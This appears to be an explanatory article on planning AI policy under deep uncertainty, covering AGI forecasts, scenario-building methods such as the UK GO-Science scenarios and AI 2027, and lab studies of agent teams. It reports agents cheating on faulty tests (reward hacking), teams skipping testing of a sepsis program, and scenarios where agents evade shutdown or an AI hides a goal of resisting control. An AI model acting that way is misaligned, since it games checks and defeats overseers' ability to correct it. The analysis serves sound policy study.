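# Planning security and policy under deep uncertainty about the long-run effects of AI agents

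## AI agents and the meaning of deep uncertainty

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis for choices where analysts cannot agree on how likely the possible consequences are. Its methods were developed largely on problems such as flood defence, water supply and climate change, where governments must pay now for projects that will last for decades. AI agents pose a similar problem over a much shorter period. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little human direction. Given a task such as repairing a faulty program or arranging a trip, it works out the steps, takes them, and changes its plan when one fails. Companies and public bodies are handing work to agents faster than anyone can establish how they will affect security, employment and public life. The people who study these effects most closely disagree about which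 outcomes are likely, and often about what evidence would settle the disagreement.

### What makes a system an agent

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described an intelligent agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, builds on that description and emphasizes a closed loop in which the system takes in observations, keeps track of the current situation, decides, acts, and uses the result to decide what to do next. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, and neither does a script that repeats the same steps whatever happens.

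*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reduces the agent loop to gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. An agent is more autonomous the further it can continue this loop without a person's approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of products on the market, includes only systems that can do most tasks independently, though they may still need the user for critical decisions.

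By late 2026, AI agents are doing serious work in mathematics and software. A large number of them working together produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that a single product, Anthropic's Claude Code, will write more than 20% of the public code contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, by the end of the year. It also cites news from the spring that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a public wiki in Germany.

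### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Risk and uncertainty mean much the same thing in ordinary speech, but *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the economist Frank Knight separated them in 1921. Risk is the part of the unknown that we can calculate, by multiplying the probability of an event by the loss it would cause. A motor insurer can calculate its risk because it knows roughly how many cars crash in a year and what the repairs cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for the part we cannot calculate this way.

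Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave "deep uncertainty" its usual meaning in a 2003 book for RAND, an American policy research institute. They define a situation as deeply uncertain when experts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, which model describes how the parts of the system affect one another, what probabilities to give the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. This is broader than Knight's uncertainty, which is about missing probabilities, because it also covers ignorance or disagreement about how the system works and which outcomes are better. Two ministries may each hold a confident forecast and still leave their government deeply uncertain, if the forecasts conflict and nobody can show which is better.

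Also in 2003, Warren Walker and colleagues divided the range between complete certainty and total ignorance into levels of uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues use a later version of this scale, in which both parts of Level 4 count as deep uncertainty.

| Level | What the planner knows | Usual way of coping | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough | Vary the inputs slightly and see whether the answer changes | Mail delivery |
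| 2 | Several futures, with probabilities | Statistics and expected values | Choosing a supermarket queue |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | A handful of scenarios | Keeping an umbrella in the car |
| 4a | Many plausible futures, with no agreed model or values | Policies that hold up widely and can change | Long-run climate policy |
| 4b | Only that the future is unknown | Readiness for surprise | Events that look obvious only afterwards |

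These levels fit parts of a problem better than they fit a whole technology. A hospital that uses an agent to sort routine letters can count the agent's mistakes for a year and treat next year's mistakes as Level 2 uncertainty. The effects of every hospital's agents bargaining with every insurer's agents are at least Level 4a, because no one has records of such bargaining to estimate them from.

### Starting from the decision

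The traditional approach to planning is called "predict, then act". Analysts forecast the future, attach probabilities to the main alternatives, and recommend the policy with the best expected result. This works well when change is slow and the past is a fair guide. The Channel Tunnel between England and France shows how it can fail. Most of the passenger forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make in response. Twenty years after opening in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted, with ruinous consequences for the project's finances. Better arithmetic would not have helped, because the error lay in assumptions that the forecasters had not examined.

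The alternative works in reverse, starting with a decision under consideration. The planner looks for futures in which that decision would fail, and changes it so that it fails in fewer of them or fails less badly. The planner then keeps watching events so that the policy can change as they unfold. Marchau and colleagues call this "monitor and adapt". Suppose a health ministry is drawing up rules for auditing the agents that hospitals use. Under the traditional approach, it must first settle how capable agents will be in five years. The alternative lets it ask instead how capable they would have to become before a yearly audit by human inspectors missed something dangerous, which is a narrower question and easier to answer.

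Lempert (2025) also argues, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when conditions are complex and deeply uncertain. If a policy rests on a forecast, opponents can challenge the policy by attacking the forecast, and an event the forecast missed can discredit both.

The newer methods take extra work. Marchau and colleagues recommend them where the uncertainty is deep, the planner has many options, and the system is too complex for experts to connect policies with results by intuition. A town council choosing between two document scanners can still predict the results and act on that prediction.

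### Too early or too late

Timing makes the problem worse. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a government can easily steer a young technology but does not know which effects to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, firms, jobs and habits have developed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

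Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma apply to agents. Early evidence is thin and soon goes out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Policy based on the programmers' impressions would have been wrong at the time, and even policy based on the trial's result would soon have been regulating tools that nobody used any more.

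How quickly entrenchment sets in is disputed. American factories took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sceptics reply, with some justification, that signing up for a chatbot is very different from rebuilding a business around it. If they are right, waiting for better evidence does little harm. If they are wrong, even "monitor and adapt" runs into difficulty, because a policy that changes in response to warnings needs time between the warning and the harm. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest timelines, the consequential decisions may have to be made before the evidence is available.

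### What the forecasters expect

Forecasters could most obviously help by giving a date, usually for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that equals people across most intellectual work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on shorter-range questions. It surveyed the panel in April and May 2026 and published the answers that June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

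Its milestone is demanding because it requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' range was wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

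The assumption matters because the headline dates leave out the one-in-five chance that the milestone does not arrive this century. Someone who held exactly the experts' median views would put the overall chance of arrival at about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance would reach 50% between those years.

RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, favour an earlier window. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) finds it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or sooner. But its definition is easier to meet than the panel's. Systems need only match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, rather than cover every occupation and beat the top tenth of professionals. The definition also sets no price limit and does not require that anyone can buy the system. The 2030 to 2040 window is for the system's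 arrival, while the panel's date is when a majority of panellists would agree that it had arrived. A system could therefore meet the first definition in 2035 and the panel's in 2050 without either forecast being wrong.

The two results also differ in kind. Negele and colleagues read some 300 documents rather than polling anyone. They relied on two existing reviews of AGI forecasts, then checked whether a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms looked likely to stop progress before AGI arrived. They found no clear barrier. They give no probability for their window, and the forecasts behind it vary much more than it suggests. One of the two reviews, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2023, pooled forecasts from formal models and got an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 27% by 2050. When it pooled forecasts based on judgement, it got 25% and 57%.

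Other groups forecast narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. The project moved its dates slightly earlier in mid-2026. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, two of the project's leading members had already moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026.

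People also disagree about values. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive overall, compared with 42.0% of the general public. About two thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, but 72.7% of experts and only 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems. The survey therefore cannot show how much of the overall gap comes from different expectations and how much from different priorities. Either would be enough to make the matter contentious for a government that must act with public consent.

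### How far to trust the forecasts

Sarma and colleagues reviewed each of the forecasting methods. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked and revised.) Surveys draw on people who know the technology, but their answers vary greatly with the wording of the questions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues treat this 69-year gap as a sign of how much framing affects the answers, though slow adoption may explain some of it. A similar survey one year earlier had put the date for outperforming humans at every task at 2060.

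Forecasting platforms and prediction markets react faster and have done well on precise, short-term questions. On Metaculus, where thousands of volunteers submit forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026. But platforms need questions that a referee can settle, so they tend to define AGI more narrowly, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier. Real-money markets are also limited because few people want to tie up their money for decades.

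Another approach projects when computers will reach a physical benchmark, such as the processing power of the human brain. A major advantage is that modellers must write down their assumptions. But estimates of the brain's capacity vary by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in such an input can shift the forecast by decades. No independent team has systematically replicated the leading models. Forecasters can also extend measured trends, such as those in computing power or test scores. This method starts from data, but it cannot foresee a sudden break, and test scores are no longer meaningful once developers train their systems to pass the tests.

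Investment is an uncertain guide to the long-run effects of AI. Large technology firms were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which suggests that they expect it to pay off, but some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind a rival. The firms that spend the most also make the boldest claims, so their spending is not independent support for those claims.

Sarma and colleagues give their highest rating for robustness to the growth of computing power, the flow of capital, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, under which models improve regularly with more data and computing power. They give their lowest rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. The ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is and do not measure whether it will prove accurate.

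The high grade for the general movement looks a little generous. Forecasters read one another, and forecasts that share sources provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The review presents Negele and colleagues' window as an independent assessment that points the same way, but RAND co-published that work, and it relies on many of the same surveys and platforms.

Forecasters also have no track record on AGI, because it has not arrived. In an analysis of 95 older predictions, the experts' were indistinguishable from the amateurs'. The closest available test is how well experts have predicted smaller milestones. In a 2025 survey, one quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. OpenAI's agents solved one in 2026. That same spring, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would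 be able to complete with 80% reliability by December. A new model came close to the experts' median of 3.4 hours before the survey had closed. These two cases prove little about AGI, but they suggest that planners cannot safely rely on expert caution. They are not evidence of how AI will affect a labour market or a power grid.

More data may not close the gap. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They disagree about whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough, how fast an economy can absorb them, and whether AI that automates AI research would compress years of progress into months. Because they disagree about how the world works, they lack an agreed model in the sense of the 2003 definition. Whether a planner should assign probabilities anyway is a separate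 dispute, but the forecasts cannot supply numbers that everyone would accept.

### What happens between agents

Even if planners had a reliable date for AGI, they would not know how agents will affect one another. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 found effects that tests of single agents miss. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that contained a faulty test, which an agent could pass only by cheating against its instructions. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*,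 gave the same job to one agent and to a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it, and across the models these lapses accounted for 84% of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent that acts for everyone with a team in which each user has a separate agent, over 77 scenarios in four settings. In the setting where researchers had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single coordinator achieved 64%.

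All three are laboratory studies with artificial features. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and set goals that no program could meet at the same time. The exact percentages will not carry over to a real hospital or software firm.

For planners, the irregularity of the results matters more than their size. The model with the 59-point gap on the sepsis task had a 3-point gap on the news recommender task, the smallest gap among the five models tested. As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, operators therefore cannot use tests of a single agent to forecast how a team of the same model will behave. Nor does a small gap on one task guarantee a small gap on the next. Small changes in wording can affect behavior as much as teammates do. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30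 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Among team agents that had neither that sentence nor any teammate's work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated.

Research will quickly resolve some of this uncertainty. Srinivasan and colleagues largely closed their gap by naming one agent as safety lead and having another write down the safety requirements. Paliskara and colleagues used better instructions to raise the success rate of one model's teams at a simulated clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single coordinator's 84.3%. But such fixes don't transfer reliably between settings. A team lead improved results at every team size when agents shared a computing budget, but when they shared a food order or a holiday booking, letting only a lead check out did about as well as running the episode again.

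## How sets of future scenarios are built

People who cannot agree on a forecast can still work out what they would do in a particular future. They usually do this with scenarios. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to test plans rather than to predict. Planners normally write several, because a team with only one tends to treat it as a forecast.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

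Herman Kahn brought scenarios into policy analysis at RAND in the 1950s. He was studying nuclear war between great powers, which nobody had fought, so he had no past cases from which to calculate how one might begin or end. Instead, he wrote out invented sequences of events and asked what a leader could do at each step. The word "scenario" came from film, where it meant a plot outline. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener explained that such a sequence should draw attention to causes and to the moments when a decision could change the course of events.

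Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Shell, adapted the method for business in the early 1970s. His team's first attempt combined the obvious uncertainties into several futures, but managers found nothing in them to act on. Wack then separated what was still uncertain from what was almost certain to happen. Some of the big exporting countries were earning more from oil than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to increase production, and a sharp rise in price looked likely. The price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and Shell's managers had at least considered the possibility beforehand. Most accounts of this success are based on articles Wack published in 1985, which describe a single case from the point of view of the person who ran it. It is impossible to test how Shell would have fared without the scenarios.

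### Two axes, or many factors

The best-known way to build a set of scenarios is the two-axis method. A team lists the forces that could shape its field and identifies the critical uncertainties, which are factors that would greatly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. It draws the two most important as crossing lines, with opposite extremes at the ends, and writes a story for each of the four quarters. A health ministry might use one axis for how capable hospital agents become and the other for whether one supplier or many provide them. One of its stories would then describe very capable agents that every hospital must buy from the same firm.

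The method is quick, and anyone can see why the four stories differ. But the stories are built around only two lines, so they can neglect other important factors. Public trust might turn out to decide whether hospitals can use agents at all, yet the ministry's stories may mention it only in passing and assume the same level of trust in all four. The lines also need to be independent. If capable agents cost so much to develop that only one firm can afford it, the quarter with many suppliers of capable agents is not a real possibility.

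Some planners use the two axes only to map their scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote five scenarios for advanced AI and placed them by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. It warned that it had not defined either dimension precisely and that the positions were approximate.

General morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, lets a team consider more factors. The team gives each factor a column and lists its possible values there. A combination consists of one value from each column. The number of combinations is the product of the column lengths, so it grows very fast as factors are added. Five factors with two values each give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024.

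Judging every combination separately would soon become impractical, so the team compares values two at a time and asks whether both could hold in the same world. Five factors with two values each give ten pairs of factors, with four pairings of values in each, so the team has 40 questions to answer. Every "no" removes all the combinations that contain that pairing, which here means 8 of the 32. This method reduces the work much more in a big table. Six factors with five values each allow 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairings, and a single "no" removes 625 combinations.

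This shortcut can miss a clash between three values. For example, scarce computing power, heavy use of AI, and models that need a lot of computing power to run cannot all occur together, although any two of them can. A more serious problem is that experts who say two things "could not coexist" may mean that they contradict each other or only that the combination seems unlikely. Removing contradictions rules out only impossible futures, but removing whatever seems unlikely leaves a set of futures as conventional as the experts' present opinions, which planners turned to scenarios to get away from.

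### The British government's AI scenarios

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), applies the method to AI. GO-Science drafted the scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. Its staff consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: what AI systems could do, who owned and had access to them, how safe they were, how widely people used them, and how much states cooperated.

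GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a June 2026 update, sets out the remaining steps. For each uncertainty, the team chose two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They cut these to 13 by testing each outcome against every other. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. They did not vote on likelihood, so these five are not necessarily the most probable futures. The finished scenarios also moved away from the extremes. GO-Science scored each one from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, and all five have at least one intermediate score. For example, "AI Wild West", in which many different actors run moderately capable systems, scores 5 for access but 3 for capability.

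For the update, GO-Science kept the framework but separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. Six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5 allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. GO-Science narrates five of them, with these scores in the headings of the narratives:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
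|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A higher score means more of the quality in the column heading. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a 5 for security means that systems act as intended and stay under human control.

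The set's most useful feature is that it includes pairs of scenarios with the same level of AI capability but different conditions otherwise. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, organisations give agents little autonomy and defences mostly keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, attackers outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of agents, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a capability score, which means that AI can do most of a remote worker's job in both. In Augmented Growth, allied states agree on safety standards and people stay involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, people drop out of most cognitive tasks, and British unemployment reaches recession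 levels. A department that tests its plans against either pair can see how much depends on things other than technical progress.

In Take-Off, the outlier among the scenarios, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. During training, the most advanced system acquired a goal of resisting human control, which it hides. Governments in an arms race dismiss the warnings and let it run critical systems.

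The scores are rough, so a difference of one point means little. Slow Burn has a 3 for distribution in its narrative but a 2 in the annex that explains the changes since 2023, and its chart shows security nearer 5 than 4. Larger changes show how much the method depends on judgement. In 2023, GO-Science published "AI Disrupts the Workforce", which combined large job losses with a 3 for use. The team later concluded that job losses on that scale would require many more firms to adopt AI, so it gave the scenario's successor, Transformation Economy, a 5 for adoption.

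The scales also go out of date. Their ends mark the limits of what GO-Science thought plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. Yet at that score AI can support scientific discoveries but not drive breakthroughs by itself, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agents having solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. AI may already be more capable than Slow Burn assumes, so it makes sense to check this before using that scenario as the cautious case.

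### No likelihoods and no British response

GO-Science gives no probabilities for the five scenarios. Estimating them was outside the project's scope, and the scenarios' design would have made it difficult. Probabilities that add up to 100% require outcomes that exclude one another and together cover every case, but the real future could combine elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. Omitting probabilities also stops a department from preparing only for the scenario rated most likely.

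But a department with one budget still has to decide how much to spend on the problems of Take-Off and how much on those of Slow Burn. By providing no probabilities, GO-Science guards against one misuse of the scenarios, but officials will then use their own, often without writing them down, so colleagues cannot challenge them.

Both sets also leave out any new policy by the British government. A department tests a proposed law by adding it to a scenario and working out what changes, and a government response already in the scenario would make the law's effect harder to isolate. GO-Science acknowledged that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. In 2023 it also avoided any largely benign future, so that policymakers would face a problem in every scenario. The 2026 team added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

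Other governments do act in the stories. In Take-Off, the leading American companies join a public-private partnership and China nationalises its AI industry, while Britain takes no comparable action and loses influence. Part of that loss comes from the exercise's own rule, so the story can make Britain look more helpless than the evidence shows. The rule also limits what the stories can explore. GO-Science concedes that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust leads to government intervention, which the rule excludes.

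GO-Science lists several other limitations. It generally assumed that more capable AI is more widely used, although high cost, law or workplace habits could keep use low. A shortage of energy or computing power might constrain AI in many futures, including some where it plays only a small part in the narrative. The scenarios have no separate axis for social effects such as loneliness and the quality of work. The higher-capability narratives are also quite uncertain. They draw partly on work by METR, a research group that measures how long a software task AI can complete on its own. At a 50% success rate, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. GO-Science warns against simply extending this trend to the whole economy, because software tasks are tidier than most intellectual work.

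The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. Its team assumed high AI capability because it thought the question for hospitals was how to deploy and govern advanced AI. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, set each further in the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible and complete. These changes made the scenarios much more useful to the department, but dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier removed the only future with a low adoption score and the only one in which capable models are available to everyone. A plan to build hospital services around agents most needs testing against a future in which they fall short of expectations.

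### One detailed story

Another approach is to develop a single narrative. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose agents take over more and more of its research. By January 2027, its newest agent triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. The company's safety team finds that this agent, if it escaped, might be able to break into other computers, copy itself there and avoid detection.

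Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors stated that their goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, which sets it apart from scenarios in the sense GO-Science uses. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team had seen no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. Kokotajlo had tried something similar alone in his 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like". He foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, among other things, but he and his colleagues admit that the essay also got many things wrong.

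The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. It drew on extended trends, on about 25 table-top exercises, in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding invented crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The first ending was a race that ends badly. The team then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point, so readers can compare the results of different decisions. It considered everything after 2026 much less certain, because from then on AI speeds up AI research and simple trends no longer hold. It thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

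The title *AI 2027* misled many people about the date. In April 2025 the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. The two can differ when a distribution has a long tail. For example, if a train comes 5, 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes late on five days, the mode is 5 minutes and the median is 10. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for general readers, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the team left the story at 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

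Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians and reported a larger retreat than had occurred. The team published its record in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. These are the median dates that the two authors gave for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
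|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Forecasts had moved somewhat later, but this did not last. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would automate all white-collar work before 2028.

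Lifland and colleagues drew on many sources for this change, most importantly a report by METR. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Planners have reason to take the new dates seriously, but also to note that the same people, revising their methods as they went, moved their dates by years in both directions between April 2025 and November 2026.

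One great advantage of a specific story is that events can contradict it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's figures with what had happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The story's fastest phase runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. More data later raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the range at 70–90%, depending on which measures were counted and how they were combined.

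They also recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI companies into a single national project by mid-2026, as it does in the story, and AI had become less prominent in public opinion than they expected. The authors graded their own predictions, so the percentages deserve some caution. A good score on chips and coding is also weak evidence that later parts of the story are right, such as how an AI comes to have goals its makers did not intend. Still, nobody can grade the GO-Science scenarios even this far, because GO-Science expects the future to contain elements of all five, and almost any future would fit that description.

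It is better to test a policy against several scenarios than against one. A security plan based on *AI 2027* would be designed for a world in which a few companies lead, the United States is some months ahead, and China tries to steal the best model. Guarding one company's model would achieve little in the Open Frontier scenario, where many organisations already have models nearly as good.

Other institutions have chosen designs between these two. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, presents four scenarios for AI progress alone, as a baseline from which others can work out the effects. RAND's eight AGI futures, published in 2025, focus on the balance of power and differ in how centralised AGI development is and which states gain from it. The OECD set suits a ministry that already has its own model of the economy or the health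 service, while RAND's suits a foreign ministry but would be of little use to a hospital.

### Whether scenarios improve judgement

A good story can make an event seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1983 paper on what they called the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they recruited 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, and asked them to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a suspension would also occur.

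Every future that contains both an invasion (A) and a suspension of relations (B) also contains a suspension, so the combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Yet the forecasters' average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. (The averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.) The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. Each forecaster judged only one version, so no individual gave contradictory estimates. Readers of a scenario are in the same position, because they see the full story and have no simpler version to compare it with.

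Detailed scenarios are prone to this error because each added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Yet ten well-explained steps may seem more convincing to a reader than three. GO-Science saw a related effect in a small study it commissioned of how members of the public reacted to its first set of scenarios. Participants found the risks tangible and easy to imagine, and the opportunities harder to grasp and value. An official who assigns private probabilities to the five narratives is likely to give too much weight to the most vivid one.

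The same pull can be useful, because most people are too sure of a single future. When asked for a range that they are 90% certain contains the right answer, they usually give one that is much too narrow. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business strategy, reported experiments in which business students gave such ranges before and after working through several scenarios. Their ranges tended to be wider afterward. That is an improvement only if the original ranges were too narrow, and students could also have widened them by doubling every range. The experiments still support using several contrasting stories, since a persuasive story about one future can offset a persuasive story about another.

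Whether this carries over from students to practitioners is less clear. In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues had transport experts judge long-range infrastructure investments before and after considering them in scenarios. After considering a single scenario, experts thought better or worse of an investment depending on how useful it would be in that future. The experiments did not find the general fall in confidence that advocates of scenarios had led people to expect. Experts who used several scenarios did come to prefer investments that left more room to change course later.

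For planning under deep uncertainty, that preference is probably more useful than a wider range on a questionnaire. But all three studies measured opinions shortly after an exercise, and none followed a decision until its results were known, so they cannot show that organisations that use scenarios end up better off. They do give a department good reason to compare its plan across several scenarios in the same session, since an official who reads only Take-Off may come away favouring whatever helps in that scenario.

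### What a handful of stories cannot cover

The five GO-Science scenarios cover more than their share of the 15,625 combinations suggests, because many combinations are incoherent and many others differ by only a single point. Counting pairs of scores is a fairer measure. No two of the scenarios share more than one score, so together they contain 75 of the 375 possible pairs, or one fifth. A carefully chosen set of 25 scenarios could contain every pair exactly once, but some would make no sense and few officials would read them all. Computers can test a plan against thousands of futures without anyone writing a narrative for each one.

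The five scenarios leave out some important combinations. Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. A department that tests its plans against all five therefore never considers a future in which extremely capable AI remains under control, or one in which rival states cooperate over it. For example, a ban on advanced agents in hospitals might look wise in Take-Off but could cause avoidable deaths in a future where the same agents were safe. Testing the ban against the five scenarios would not reveal that risk.

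A score for 2030 also does not show how the change unfolded. Two countries could both reach 4 for labour displacement, one through steady losses over four years and the other through a collapse in the final six months. The first would have time to retrain people, while the second would need emergency payments.

Adding scenarios cannot make up for a factor missing from the table used to build them. The laboratory studies of agent teams found large effects from a sentence in the instructions or from a teammate's cheating that had been accepted. In the GO-Science framework, such interactions have to fit under security, and they appear in the Open Frontier scenario as one of several ways operators lose control. If these interactions turn out to matter as much as capability, an important factor will be missing from all 15,625 combinations.

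## How imagined AI adversaries are written and played out

In the GO-Science scenarios, uncontrolled agents are one problem among several, but security planners sometimes start with the opponent. A speculative adversary scenario centres on an opponent of a kind or strength that nobody has yet met, such as an AI agent that has escaped its owner's control. Analysts have no past campaigns by such an opponent to study, so someone has to invent it. Planners can then use the invented opponent in a table-top exercise to see how people would respond.

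### Working back from an invented threat

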